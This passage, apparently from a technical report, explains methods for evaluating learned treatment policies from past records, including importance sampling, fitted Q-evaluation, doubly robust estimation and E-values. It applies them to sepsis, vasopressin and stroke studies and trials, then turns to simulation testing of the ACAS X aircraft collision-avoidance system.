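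Another problem with ordinary importance sampling is that the number of matching records varies by chance. If 16 records matched instead of 10, and 11 of those patients died, the estimated death rate would be 11 × 1,000 / 10,000, or 110%. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which gives 11/16, or 69%. In this example it reduces the standard error from about 20 percentage points to about 16.

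The weighted version has some bias when there are few records. With only one record, for example, the weight cancels out, and the estimate is that patient's outcome under past practice. The bias disappears as records accumulate, and the weighted version is usually the more accurate of the two.

The expected number of matching records, out of 10,000, falls quickly as departures from practice become rarer or more numerous:

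| How often staff took the recommended action | One departure | Two departures | Three departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

The more unconventional a policy is, the less the hospital can learn about it from past records. If a policy departed from usual practice in three ways, each of which staff chose 10% of the time, the hospital would need a million patients to find 1,000 matching records. A single departure as rare as AlphaGo's move 37, at one in 10,000, would match about one of the 10,000 records. Frequent small disagreements reduce the number of matches just as a few large ones do. If staff agreed with a policy 90% of the time at each of 48 hourly decisions, only about 64 of the 10,000 records would match throughout.

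The matching patients may also be unusual. When Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their intensive care stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for patients in general, because a short stay gives doctors fewer chances to disagree with the policy. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. With one estimator, never treating anyone looked like the best policy, because it matched only patients well enough to go without treatment.

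One common workaround is to "soften" the policy, so that it takes the recommended action most of the time and another action otherwise. If there are two possible actions at each of the three points and the softened policy follows the recommendation 90% of the time, the effective sample size rises from 10 to about 19. At 70%, it rises to 80. But the 70% policy carries out all three recommendations for only 34% of patients, so the estimate is no longer for the policy the hospital wanted to evaluate.

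Another refinement weights each intermediate result only by the decisions that came before it. This reduces the variance of the estimate when results arrive throughout treatment, as blood sugar readings do in diabetes care. It helps little when the result being measured is survival, which doctors learn only at the end.

### Using a model to fill the gaps

*Fitted Q-evaluation*, which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, splits each record into separate decisions, so it can use records that match the policy only in part. A patient whose doctor followed the recommendation only at the third point still provides evidence about that point. In the example with three departures, about 1,000 records bear on each departure, but only ten match all three.

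The method estimates a function Q(s, a), which is the expected outcome if staff take action a in situation s and follow the new policy from then on. It works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary guess for Q.
2. For each recorded decision, calculate a target, which is the immediate result plus the current Q for the next situation, assuming that the new policy chooses the next action.
3. Fit a regression model that predicts the targets from the situation and the action. This model becomes the new Q.
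4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Average Q over the patients' starting situations, using the new policy's first action in each.

Suppose 20% of stable patients and 60% of unstable patients die after receiving the recommended action at the last decision. After the recommended action at the previous decision, 70% of patients are stable and 30% are unstable. The estimated death rate under both recommendations is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%. This calculation works even if no patient received both recommended actions.

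This lowers the variance but introduces two sources of bias. First, the method assumes that a patient's recorded situation captures everything about earlier treatment that affects later results. If the first drug slowly damages the kidneys and the file does not yet show it, combining evidence from different patients will miss the harm. Second, the regression model returns a number for every combination of situation and action, including ones that nobody has tried. That number can look plausible even when it is wrong, whereas importance sampling tends to fail visibly, with a tiny effective sample size or a death rate of 110%.

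Jiang and Li observe that the bias of regression methods, which can be very large, is generally hard to measure from the data. Gottesman and colleagues also built a model of how patients' conditions change and used it to estimate the value of their learned policy. The estimate implied that no patient would die under this policy, although 21% of the patients in the records had died.

*Doubly robust estimation* combines the two approaches. It starts with a model's prediction and uses the matching records to correct it. For a single decision, each record contributes

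(prediction under the new policy) + w × (actual outcome − prediction for the action taken)

and the estimate is the average of these contributions. Suppose staff take a recommended action 10% of the time, and a model predicts that 30% of patients who receive it will die. Among 10,000 patients, 1,100 happen to receive it instead of the expected 1,000, and 385 of them (35%) die. Importance sampling gives 10 × 385 / 10,000 = 38.5%, because it treats the extra patients as if they were extra deaths. The model expected 330 deaths among the 1,100, so the doubly robust estimate is 30% + 10 × (385 − 330) / 10,000 = 35.5%. The model was wrong by 5 points, but it was close enough to remove most of the error.

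The method is called doubly robust because its estimate approaches the true value as records accumulate if either the outcome model or the estimated probabilities of past decisions are correct. But a missing confounder can make both wrong.

Doubly robust estimation cannot make up for a shortage of matching records either. Jiang and Li's version for a series of decisions corrects the model at each step. In the example with three departures, the correction for the final outcome still depends on the same ten patients, so one more death among them raises the estimated death rate by 10 percentage points. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also notes that the method's performance depends on the effective sample size. Jiang and Li prove that in some settings no unbiased method can have a lower variance than theirs, because the records lack the information needed to reduce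 it.

A policy that a program learned from one set of records also needs testing on another. Otherwise the estimate will be too favourable, because the program chose the policy partly for its lucky results in the first set.

### Which estimator to use

Researchers can check these methods properly only where they know the right answer. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, including a driving game. They estimated each new policy's value from data that another policy had generated, then ran the new policy 10,000 times to find its true value.

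No estimator was consistently the best. One that combined fitted Q-evaluation with importance weights did as well as any other recommended method, but it came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the conditions. Every method was less accurate when the new policy differed greatly from the old one or the series of decisions was long. When data were scarce and the policies differed greatly, methods like fitted Q-evaluation tended to do better than those that relied on importance weights. Methods that combined the two approaches did better when the model left out important information, but poor estimates of past behaviour could make them worse than a simple regression.

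A hospital cannot run the new policy 10,000 times to find out which of these conditions it is in. Zhao recommends applying several estimators to see whether they agree, but adds that agreement is only a diagnostic because the methods share assumptions. If doctors acted on information missing from the files, all the estimates may agree and still be wrong.

### Restricting the policy to what staff have tried

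If records cannot evaluate a policy that departs far from practice, one option is to consider only policies that they can evaluate, as Gottesman and colleagues recommend. They argue that doctors cannot use records to discover an excellent treatment that nobody has tried, but can use them to imitate "the best doctors at their best moments".

Programs can apply the restriction while they learn, which is called *pessimistic* offline learning. Suppose 120 of 400 patients died after action A (30%), and 1 of 8 died after action B (12.5%). A program that picks the lowest observed death rate will choose B. A pessimistic program compares the highest plausible death rates instead. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 35% for A and about 53% for B, so the program chooses A. Other versions forbid actions that staff rarely or never took in a given situation. Zhao points out that such methods reduce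 guessing beyond the data but cannot correct a comparison that confounding has distorted.

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, go further and build the policy directly from common practice. They fit a decision tree, which uses a sequence of yes-or-no questions to sort patients into groups that doctors tend to treat alike. The strictest form of their policy gives every patient the most common treatment in their group, while looser forms allow the two or three most common. Such a policy could improve on current practice if the most common treatment is usually better than the ones other doctors choose.

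They tested the idea on records of rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, and compared it with four policies from reinforcement learning. For arthritis, the effective sample size was 406 for the most-common-treatment policy and between 3 and 7 for the learned ones. For sepsis, it was 64 for the most-common-treatment policy and between 2 and 19 for the learned ones. Two of the learned policies came from methods designed to stay close to the data, so even these methods can produce policies that cannot be evaluated from the records.

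The sepsis results also show why an estimate means little without its effective sample size. On a scale from −100 (every patient dies) to 100 (every patient survives), current practice scored 71.6 and the most-common-treatment policy scored 74.1. A policy that chose treatments at random scored highest, at 97.9. That score implies that about 99% of patients would survive, but the estimate's effective sample size was 1.6.

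Matsson and colleagues estimated that the most-common-treatment policy would clearly outperform current practice in arthritis. In sepsis, the difference was small compared with the uncertainty. They acknowledge that the records may omit some confounders, which could make policies that use observed outcomes look better than they are.

Restricting a policy to common treatments excludes all unconventional recommendations, including the largest departures from practice, which an organisation most needs help to judge. Even a modest attempt to improve on common practice can remove most of the usable evidence. Matsson and colleagues also tested a policy that chose, from the three most common treatments, the one with the best average outcome. In sepsis, this cut the effective sample size from 64 to about 7.

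How much the restriction limits an organisation depends on how the new policy departs from current practice. It may matter little for a change of timing or dose, since staff already vary these. Combining records from hospitals with different habits, such as those from Pennsylvania and California in the vasopressin study, can widen the range of recorded choices. However, patients and care also differ between hospitals in other ways, and those differences may become confounders.

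The hospital could also evaluate its three departures one at a time, with about 1,000 matching records for each. That would be enough if their effects simply add together. If the third action helps only patients who have received the first two, separate evaluations will miss the benefit. For an action that nobody has taken, restriction means giving up the proposal or finding evidence elsewhere.

### How strong hidden confounding would have to be

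Analysts cannot test for confounders that the records omit, but they can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced a simple measure for this, the *E-value*. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the observed effect, after the analysis has adjusted for everything in the records.

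Suppose that, after adjustment, 40% of patients who received the recommended action died, compared with 50% of those who did not. The risk ratio of the recommended action to the alternative is 0.8. The formula needs a number above 1, so the analyst inverts it to get RR = 1.25. Then

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) ≈ 1.81

A hidden factor could therefore account for the whole benefit if it multiplied the risk of death by 1.81 and was 1.81 times as common among patients who did not receive the action, but not if both ratios were smaller.

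The formula comes from a limit on how much distortion a hidden factor can cause, which *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) sets out. If the factor is *a* times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*, it can change the risk ratio by at most

a × b / (a + b − 1)

If a and b both equal x, and the expression equals RR, then x² − 2 × RR × x + RR = 0. The larger solution is the E-value.

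The two ratios do not have to be equal. A factor that tripled the risk of death would need to be only about 1.43 times as common in one group as in the other to explain the same result. But a factor with both ratios at 1.81 produces the full distortion only if everyone in one of the groups has it. If 36% of untreated patients and 20% of treated patients had the factor, it would change the risk ratio by a factor of only about 1.11.

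In the earlier example of a useless drug, the death rates of 42.5% and 30% give a ratio of about 1.42 and an E-value of about 2.19. Frailty tripled the risk of death and was 2.25 times as common among untreated patients. Both figures exceed 2.19, so frailty was strong enough to produce the apparent benefit. An analyst without data on frailty would have only the E-value, and would have to ask doctors whether they noticed any factor that strong at the bedside. The analyst can also compare the E-value with the effects of recorded factors. If organ failure is recorded, triples the risk of death and strongly affects treatment, an unrecorded factor might well do the same.

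Chance can distort an estimate, as confounding can. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) recommends also calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. If 1,000 patients received the recommended action and 9,000 did not, the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio of 0.8 is about 0.866. The E-value is 1.58 for that end, compared with 1.81 for the estimate itself. If only ten patients received the action, the interval runs from about 0.37 to 1.71. Because this interval includes 1, chance alone could explain the result, and the E-value for the interval is 1.

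Using an odds ratio in place of a risk ratio can make a result look more robust than it is. In the same example, the odds of death are 1.5 times as high without the recommended action, and putting 1.5 into the formula gives an E-value of 2.37. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking the square root of the odds ratio first when at least 15% of patients have the outcome. The E-value is then 1.75, much closer to the correct 1.81.

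Organisations often need to know only that a new policy is not much worse than the old one, and *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) extends the E-value to such claims. Suppose the estimated risk ratio of the new policy to the old is 1, and the organisation will accept a ratio up to 1.10. Hidden confounding would have to lower the ratio from 1.10 to 1, for which the same formula gives an E-value of 1.10 + √(1.10 × 0.10) ≈ 1.43, so a fairly weak hidden factor could be enough to make an unacceptable policy look equivalent.

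*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) cautions that E-values cannot handle confounding by many variables at once. This is a serious limitation in intensive care, where a doctor may respond to a patient's colour, breathing and history together, and may do so every hour.

A large E-value also does not rule out errors other than the one it measures. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports an E-value of 18.37 for the apparent benefit of a learned stroke treatment policy, but that benefit largely disappeared once Rhee adjusted the outcome score for how ill patients had been at the start. The figure was not a standard E-value, because Rhee calculated it from the estimate divided by its standard error, not from a risk ratio.

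## What past records have shown in sepsis and stroke care

Sepsis is a popular subject for learned treatment policies, partly because researchers can use large public databases of intensive care records. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. For every four hours of a patient's stay, it recommended one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine and vasopressin). They trained it on about 17,000 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on about 79,000 admissions at other US hospitals.

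Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the program's choices were on average better than those of human doctors, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 review for intensive care doctors. They also reported that patients died least often when their doctors had happened to give the doses the program recommended. This may simply reflect patients who were easier to treat, rather than better doses. Doctors give unusually large doses to patients who are not responding to ordinary ones, and those patients die more often whatever anyone recommends.

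The claim that the AI Clinician outperformed doctors rested on weighted importance sampling. Rhee notes that Komorowski and colleagues reported neither an effective sample size nor a fitted Q-evaluation, although fitted Q-evaluation did not yet exist. The missing effective sample size matters more, because when Gottesman and colleagues tested a similar sepsis policy, hardly any patients had any weight in the estimate. Three of the AI Clinician's five authors co-wrote that critique. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined the treatments that the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment.

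Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, claimed superhuman decision-making for a sepsis policy they had evaluated on past records.

### The vasopressin study

Kalimouttou and colleagues studied a narrower question, whether to start vasopressin in a given hour, and ran more checks. They trained their program on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested the resulting rule on another 628 patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients at other hospitals.

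The rule differs from doctors' practice mainly by treating nearly three times as many patients. It typically starts the drug only an hour sooner, four hours after the onset of shock instead of five. But in the Boston records, it started the drug an hour later than doctors did. The patients it selects are also less ill when they start, with a typical organ failure score of 7 out of 24, compared with 9 for the patients doctors chose.

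The program learned by maximising a score. A patient's score rose by 1 point for each hour of survival and by 3 points when organ function improved over the next six hours. It also rose by 1 point each for a fall in lactate (an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen), the recovery of low blood pressure, and a lower norepinephrine dose. It fell by 20 points if the patient died. The Bottom Line calculates that, counting only the points for survival and death, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours.

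Some of these points reward surrogate outcomes that vasopressin improves directly. The drug raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so a policy that starts it often could score well even if no patients lived longer. Murray and colleagues warn that small rewards of this kind can accumulate hour after hour and disproportionately influence the policy.

The rule scored 31 points more per patient than the doctors' actual decisions, as estimated by weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 Californian patients alone, the difference was 15 points, but the interval, −48 to 129, was too wide to show whether the rule did better or worse than the doctors. There was little overlap between the rule's decisions and those of the doctors, who had started the drug in the hour the rule chose for only 4% of the patients it selected.

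Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared deaths directly. For each hour, they noted whether the doctor's action matched the rule's, then weighted the records to balance the measured differences between patients. The odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high when the two actions matched (0.73 to 0.91). That ratio would lower a death rate of 40% to about 35%. Patients whose treatment matched the rule also had about half the odds of needing a kidney machine, but the same odds of needing a ventilator. Some records needed very large weights, which the researchers capped. Capping makes an estimate more stable but also biases it, and The Bottom Line would have liked to know how many records this affected.

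The result depended on choices that have little to do with vasopressin. The program discounted future points by 1% an hour, so an outcome a day ahead kept 79% of its value. With a discount of 5% an hour, the outcome kept only 29%, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, and its interval (0.79 to 1.11) included 1, the value for no effect. The results also lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour time steps instead of one-hour ones, or gave each component of the scoring the same weight.

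### Checks for hidden confounding

The study's E-value was 1.46. This means a hidden factor could be enough to account for the whole association if it raised the risk of death by 46% and was 46% more common among patients whose doctors departed from the rule. The same formula gives 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, and both thresholds are low. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and an undrained abscess could plausibly raise the risk of death by more than 46%. The program also had no access to heart ultrasound results or to how the patient had responded to fluid, which doctors use to decide whether to start the drug.

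Hospitals that start vasopressin early might also be better hospitals, so Kalimouttou and colleagues added hospital and intensive care unit characteristics to the analysis of the Pennsylvania data. They describe the resulting odds ratio of 0.87 as consistent with their other results, but its interval (0.75 to 1.01) just includes 1, the value for no effect.

They also ran *falsification tests*, in which a sound analysis should find no association. In the first, they checked whether agreement with the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, which no treatment could influence. In the second, they replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary one that starts vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. Neither test found a significant association, with odds ratios of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44) and 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30).

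The tests provide less reassurance than they seem to. The odd-and-even test should have given 1, but its estimate was off by about three quarters of the distance between 0.81 and 1 on a logarithmic scale. The test would probably also fail to detect the confounding that matters most here, because a hidden illness raises deaths in both odd and even hours.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 millimoles per litre. The odds of death were significantly higher when treatment agreed with these rules. The rules may be worse than ordinary practice, or patients treated this way may have been sicker in ways the adjustment didn't account for. In the second case, the same adjustment may also have failed for the learned rule.

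### Why agreeing with the rule is not a trial result

Doctors' reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the rule may be related to the patient's prognosis. Random assignment prevents this kind of confounding.

Suppose vasopressin has no effect on survival, and the rule recommends it for 1,000 patients. For 100 of them, the doctors and the family have agreed not to add any more treatment, and 90 of these patients die. Of the other 900, 35% die with or without the drug, and doctors happen to give it to 300 of them. The death rate is then 35% among the 300 patients whose doctors followed the rule. Among the other 700 it is 43%, because the 90 deaths above are added to 210 among the 600 others who did not get the drug. Following the rule appears to save lives, although the drug does nothing. The program's hourly measurements did not include decisions to limit treatment, so an analyst could not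 have adjusted for them.

Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may instead be a sign of a more watchful team, whose patients might do better for many other reasons. They conclude that the rule needs randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* describes other researchers' doubly robust analysis of two of the three outside databases from the vasopressin study. In both, adding vasopressin early made no significant difference to mortality compared with using norepinephrine alone. The analysis did not test the learned rule, so the two results can both be right. But if early vasopressin had a large benefit for most patients, the analysis would probably have shown some sign of it.

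### Stroke treatment and reward-embedded confounding

Rhee's stroke-treatment study concerns a problem in the score that a program learns to maximise. The data come from a registry of stroke patients at 20 large South Korean hospitals, and the main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted since April 2018. Rhee trained policies to choose anti-clotting drugs, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The score depended mainly on each patient's disability three months later, measured on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

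The main learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors' choices under fitted Q-evaluation (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients whose condition worsened in the first 72 hours, the advantage rose to 0.0101 and became highly significant (p = 0.0002). One point on the disability scale is worth about 0.167 in these units, so this advantage was only about 0.06 of a point. A reader who looked only at the p-value might still have taken it as good evidence for the policy.

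Rhee attributes the improvement to *reward-embedded confounding*, in which the score reflects how ill patients were at the start as well as how well the treatment worked. Suppose two drugs work equally well. Of 1,000 patients, half have mild strokes and end up with a disability score of 1, and half have severe strokes and end up with a score of 3. Doctors give drug A to 400 of the mild patients and 100 of the severe ones, and drug B to the rest. The average score is then 1.4 on drug A and 2.6 on drug B. A program that does not distinguish mild strokes from severe ones will recommend drug A for everyone and predict an average of 1.4, but the actual average would be 2.0.

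The remedy is to subtract each patient's expected disability from the outcome. In this example, every patient then scores 0 on either drug, and the false advantage disappears. Rhee predicted three-month disability from 743 recorded characteristics, leaving out treatment, and scored patients on the difference between the actual and predicted values. The advantage fell from 0.0069 to 0.0033. When Rhee also adjusted the penalty for early worsening, the advantage fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025. Neither adjusted figure was statistically significant. For disability after a year, adjustment turned an advantage of 0.0133 into a disadvantage of 0.0004.

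If an evaluation already compares patients with equally severe strokes, subtracting their expected disability should not change the estimated difference between two policies, because the same amount comes off both scores. The estimate did change, which suggests that the evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity. One reason may be that the prediction used 743 characteristics, while the policy and its evaluation used only 421. Rhee also trained a new policy for each version of the score, so part of the change may reflect different recommendations. Reward-embedded confounding may therefore be ordinary confounding that the evaluation did not remove. Subtracting the expected outcome is a useful check in either case, since a real benefit should mostly remain.

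### What the E-value and the effective sample size showed

Rhee correctly argues that the E-value of 18.37 gave no warning because it concerns factors missing from the records, and stroke severity was recorded. But the number was also unreliable, because Rhee's non-standard calculation depends on how many of the study's 15 overlapping estimates count as independent. The E-value is 18 if three do and 302 if all 15 do. VanderWeele and Ding suggest a different conversion for outcomes measured on a scale, which gives an E-value of only about 1.2 for an improvement this small. A standard E-value would therefore have shown that even weak hidden confounding could explain the result.

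The effective sample size was about 94 patients out of 44,894, or 0.21%, which was a clear warning. Doctors prescribed an anticoagulant without a statin to only 2.5% of patients, but the learned policy recommended it far more often for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The few records that matched the policy received enormous weights, the largest nearly a quadrillion. Rhee therefore rejected importance sampling and relied on fitted Q-evaluation.

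The study has several weaknesses as a general warning. Its only author, Rhee, works for the medical AI company JLK, and its data come from one country's registry. Rhee tried 14 versions of the score, so a result with p = 0.048 could easily be luck. An earlier comparison of five kinds of learning program under a common score had found no improvement. The estimates were also unstable. When Rhee adjusted the three-month outcome but not the penalty for early worsening, the policy appeared worse than doctors by 0.0065. Errors of that size could produce most of the apparent benefit.

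Subtracting expected disability could also remove part of a real benefit. Rhee estimates that it removes at most 27%, which would still leave the improvement too small to matter to patients. But these hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely, so any policy may have had little to improve. The study shows that a false improvement can look convincing, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens elsewhere.

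The vasopressin study's 31-point advantage could have the same problem, because its score also reflects how ill patients were at the start. The study's odds ratio is based on deaths rather than the score, so it avoids this problem, but ordinary confounding could still bias it.

### Errors in the timing of records

Hospital staff take measurements and change treatments at irregular times, and researchers usually group these events into equal time intervals before training a program. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 used data grouped this way. Four-hour intervals are standard in sepsis research.

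Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 9:00 and a doctor increases the norepinephrine dose at 9:10. Both events belong to the interval from 8:00 to 12:00. If researchers average the blood pressure over that interval, the average includes the recovery the drug produced, so the doctor appears to have treated a patient with nearly normal pressure. Researchers usually solve this by pairing each treatment with measurements from the interval before, but then the low reading appears to come after the dose increase, as though the drug had caused it.

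Frost and colleagues measured this problem in intensive care patients on insulin. When a glucose reading prompted a change in dose, sorting the records into time intervals reversed the order of the two events in over 70% of cases. Wider intervals made the problem worse. Averaging the readings also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

To find out whether such errors matter, they trained programs on simulated records of 30 virtual patients with diabetes and then let the programs treat the virtual patients. Programs trained on four-hour intervals did up to 60% worse than programs trained on the original timings, and also did worse than the simulated doctor whose records they had learned from. When fitted Q-evaluation used records sorted into two-hour or four-hour intervals, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the programs achieved, because it repeated the errors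 of the training data. It was reasonably accurate on records with the original timings.

The effect may be larger or smaller in sepsis. The simulator chose decision times at random, whereas a real doctor acts sooner when a patient deteriorates. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's simplicity may have exaggerated the damage.

The best evidence from sepsis also favours shorter intervals. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) compared several interval lengths and got the best and most stable results overall with one and two hours. The AI Clinician used four-hour intervals. The vasopressin study used one-hour intervals, but its results were no longer significant at two hours. If both lengths are reasonable, a benefit that appears with only one of them is a doubtful basis for changing treatment.

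### What trials have found

Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied entirely on past records, two used a simulator and three tested their policies on people. Nobody appears to have tested the vasopressin rule in a trial. But a randomised trial published in October 2026 tested its main idea, that doctors should start vasopressin when patients are on a lower dose of norepinephrine.

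*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho each switched between two strategies. One recommended vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other recommended it at 0.4. Doctors could depart from the strategy in force.

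HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) gives the results for 3,959 patients. Within 28 days, 31.8% died under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one, a difference that was not significant. Among the patients whose care was most likely to differ, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. Patients typically started it at doses of 0.14 and 0.34, respectively, close to the learned rule's 0.20 and the doctors' 0.37 in the vasopressin study. The trial therefore compared something similar to the rule's timing with something similar to established practice.

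If the odds ratio of 0.81 reflected a real effect and every patient's treatment had changed, deaths would have fallen from 33.0% to about 28.5%. But only about an additional quarter of the patients received the drug, though others received it sooner. If only those additional patients benefited, deaths would have fallen by about 1 percentage point, which is roughly what happened. Assuming groups of equal size, the trial's margin of error from chance alone is about 3 percentage points, and similarities between patients at the same hospital would widen it. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that a general policy of starting earlier has a large benefit, but it could not have detected a small one. It also used one threshold for everyone, while the learned rule uses lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began.

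The trial also gives little support to the kidney finding. In the records, agreement with the rule was associated with about half the odds of needing dialysis (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.49). In the trial, patients under both strategies had a median of 29 days without dialysis. A median can hide a change among the minority who need dialysis, so this doesn't rule out a benefit. But the interval from the records is narrow only because there were many of them. It doesn't account for confounding, which could have produced the whole association.

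Infosalus' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* reports that Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient's condition worsens before adding vasopressin. The lack of a significant difference does not quite establish that waiting is safe. By the same rough calculation, waiting could be up to about 4 percentage points worse, and whether that is acceptable depends on the non-inferiority margin an organisation sets.

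A smaller trial at the Cleveland Clinic, CASPER, is preparing for a more precise comparison. Software in the hospital's electronic records randomly assigns patients to early or standard timing and prompts their doctors to start vasopressin. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock (CASPER-Pilot)*, the early prompt appears at norepinephrine doses of 10 to 20 micrograms per minute and the standard one at 20 to 35. For an 80-kilogram patient, the early range is about 0.13 to 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which includes the learned rule's typical dose.

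CASPER is a pilot, planned for 300 patients, that mainly tests whether prompts can produce two groups that start the drug at clearly different doses. It began in April 2025 and was still recruiting in June 2026, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients*. No results have appeared, and 300 patients will be too few to show a realistic effect on survival. Detecting a fall in deaths from 40% to 35% would take about 1,470 patients in each group, by the formula for comparing two proportions.

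Another randomised trial will test a larger departure from practice. *Early multimodal vasopressor strategy in septic shock (TRICYCLE)* describes how the trial will compare the usual stepwise approach with combining several vasopressors early. Patients can enter the trial at a norepinephrine dose of 0.15, well below the dose at which guidelines recommend adding vasopressin.

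## Testing in simulation: the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X

Engineers tested ACAS X, a replacement for TCAS, mainly in simulation. A computer generates an encounter between two aircraft, moves them second by second, applies the system's advice and records how close they come. Counting real collisions would take too long, since every jet airliner in the world might have to fly with the system for 26 years. Records of past flights aren't enough either, because near-collisions are rare and no pilot in the recorded ones was following ACAS X.

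The computer can run the same encounter with no collision-avoidance system, with TCAS and with ACAS X, and compare the three outcomes, whereas a real encounter has only one. Because the simulated outcomes come from a model, engineers also have to show that the model resembles real flight.

### Hand-written rules and a computed table

TCAS gives pilots two kinds of warning. A *traffic alert* tells them that another aircraft is near, and a *resolution advisory* tells them to climb, descend, level off or keep their vertical speed within limits. To choose an advisory, TCAS assumes both aircraft will continue in a straight line. If that would soon bring them too close, it calculates what would happen if its own pilot waited five seconds and then climbed or descended in a standard way. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest advisory in that direction that gives enough.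 In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft need 400 feet of separation, and TCAS chooses a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. "Do not climb" would leave too little separation, and a descent at 2,500 feet per minute would give more than necessary.

Many other rules deal with sensor errors, second intruders, and when to strengthen or reverse an advisory. The logic can fail when people act in ways its designers did not expect. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that TCAS would have prevented the Überlingen collision if it had detected that one crew was descending against its advice and had instructed the other crew to climb instead. The current version, TCAS II 7.1, includes a rule for this situation.

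ACAS X derives its advice from a model in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. Its designers set penalties for near-collisions and alerts, and smaller ones for strengthening or reversing an advisory. For vertical advice, the system describes each situation by the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.

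The method of working backwards from the moment of possible collision is called *dynamic programming*. Suppose a near-collision costs 1,000 points and an advisory costs 20. Ten seconds before the aircraft meet, they might still be on a collision course. An advisory would leave a 1% chance of a near-collision, and no advisory would leave a 5% chance. The expected costs are

advisory: 20 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 30

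no advisory: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

so the program chooses the advisory and records a cost of 30 for this situation. Alternatively, the aircraft might have drifted apart by then, so that the risk without an advisory is only 0.5%. Staying silent costs 5, which is less than the price of any advisory, and the program records 5.

If these two situations are equally likely to follow from a point one step earlier, waiting at that point has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5. An immediate advisory has a penalty of at least 20, so the program waits. ACAS X's delayed alerts result from this kind of calculation.

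The real calculation can involve as many as 10 million situations. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the sensors never give an exact position, so ACAS X looks up each action's penalty in several possible situations, weights the penalties by how likely each situation is, and selects the action with the lowest average penalty.

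Engineers can read a TCAS rule and argue about it, but an entry in the ACAS X table comes without reasons. This is a limited disadvantage, because engineers have to simulate either system to find out how it behaves. Katz and colleagues say that changing one TCAS rule can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. With ACAS X, engineers can also debate the model and the costs. If an advisory's cost is too low compared with that of a near-collision, the computer will find the best policy for the wrong objective, and pilots will get too many advisories. The ACAS X team spent 15 months alternating between simulations and adjustments to get this balance right.

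### Encounters built from radar data

Simulated aircraft have to behave like real ones, so American engineers working on ACAS X built an *encounter model*, a probability model of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. They based it on nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. The model uses Bayesian networks, which record how each variable depends on others, so simulated aircraft at higher altitudes also tend to fly faster, as real ones do. One network generates the starting positions and speeds, and a second simulates how the aircraft move from there.

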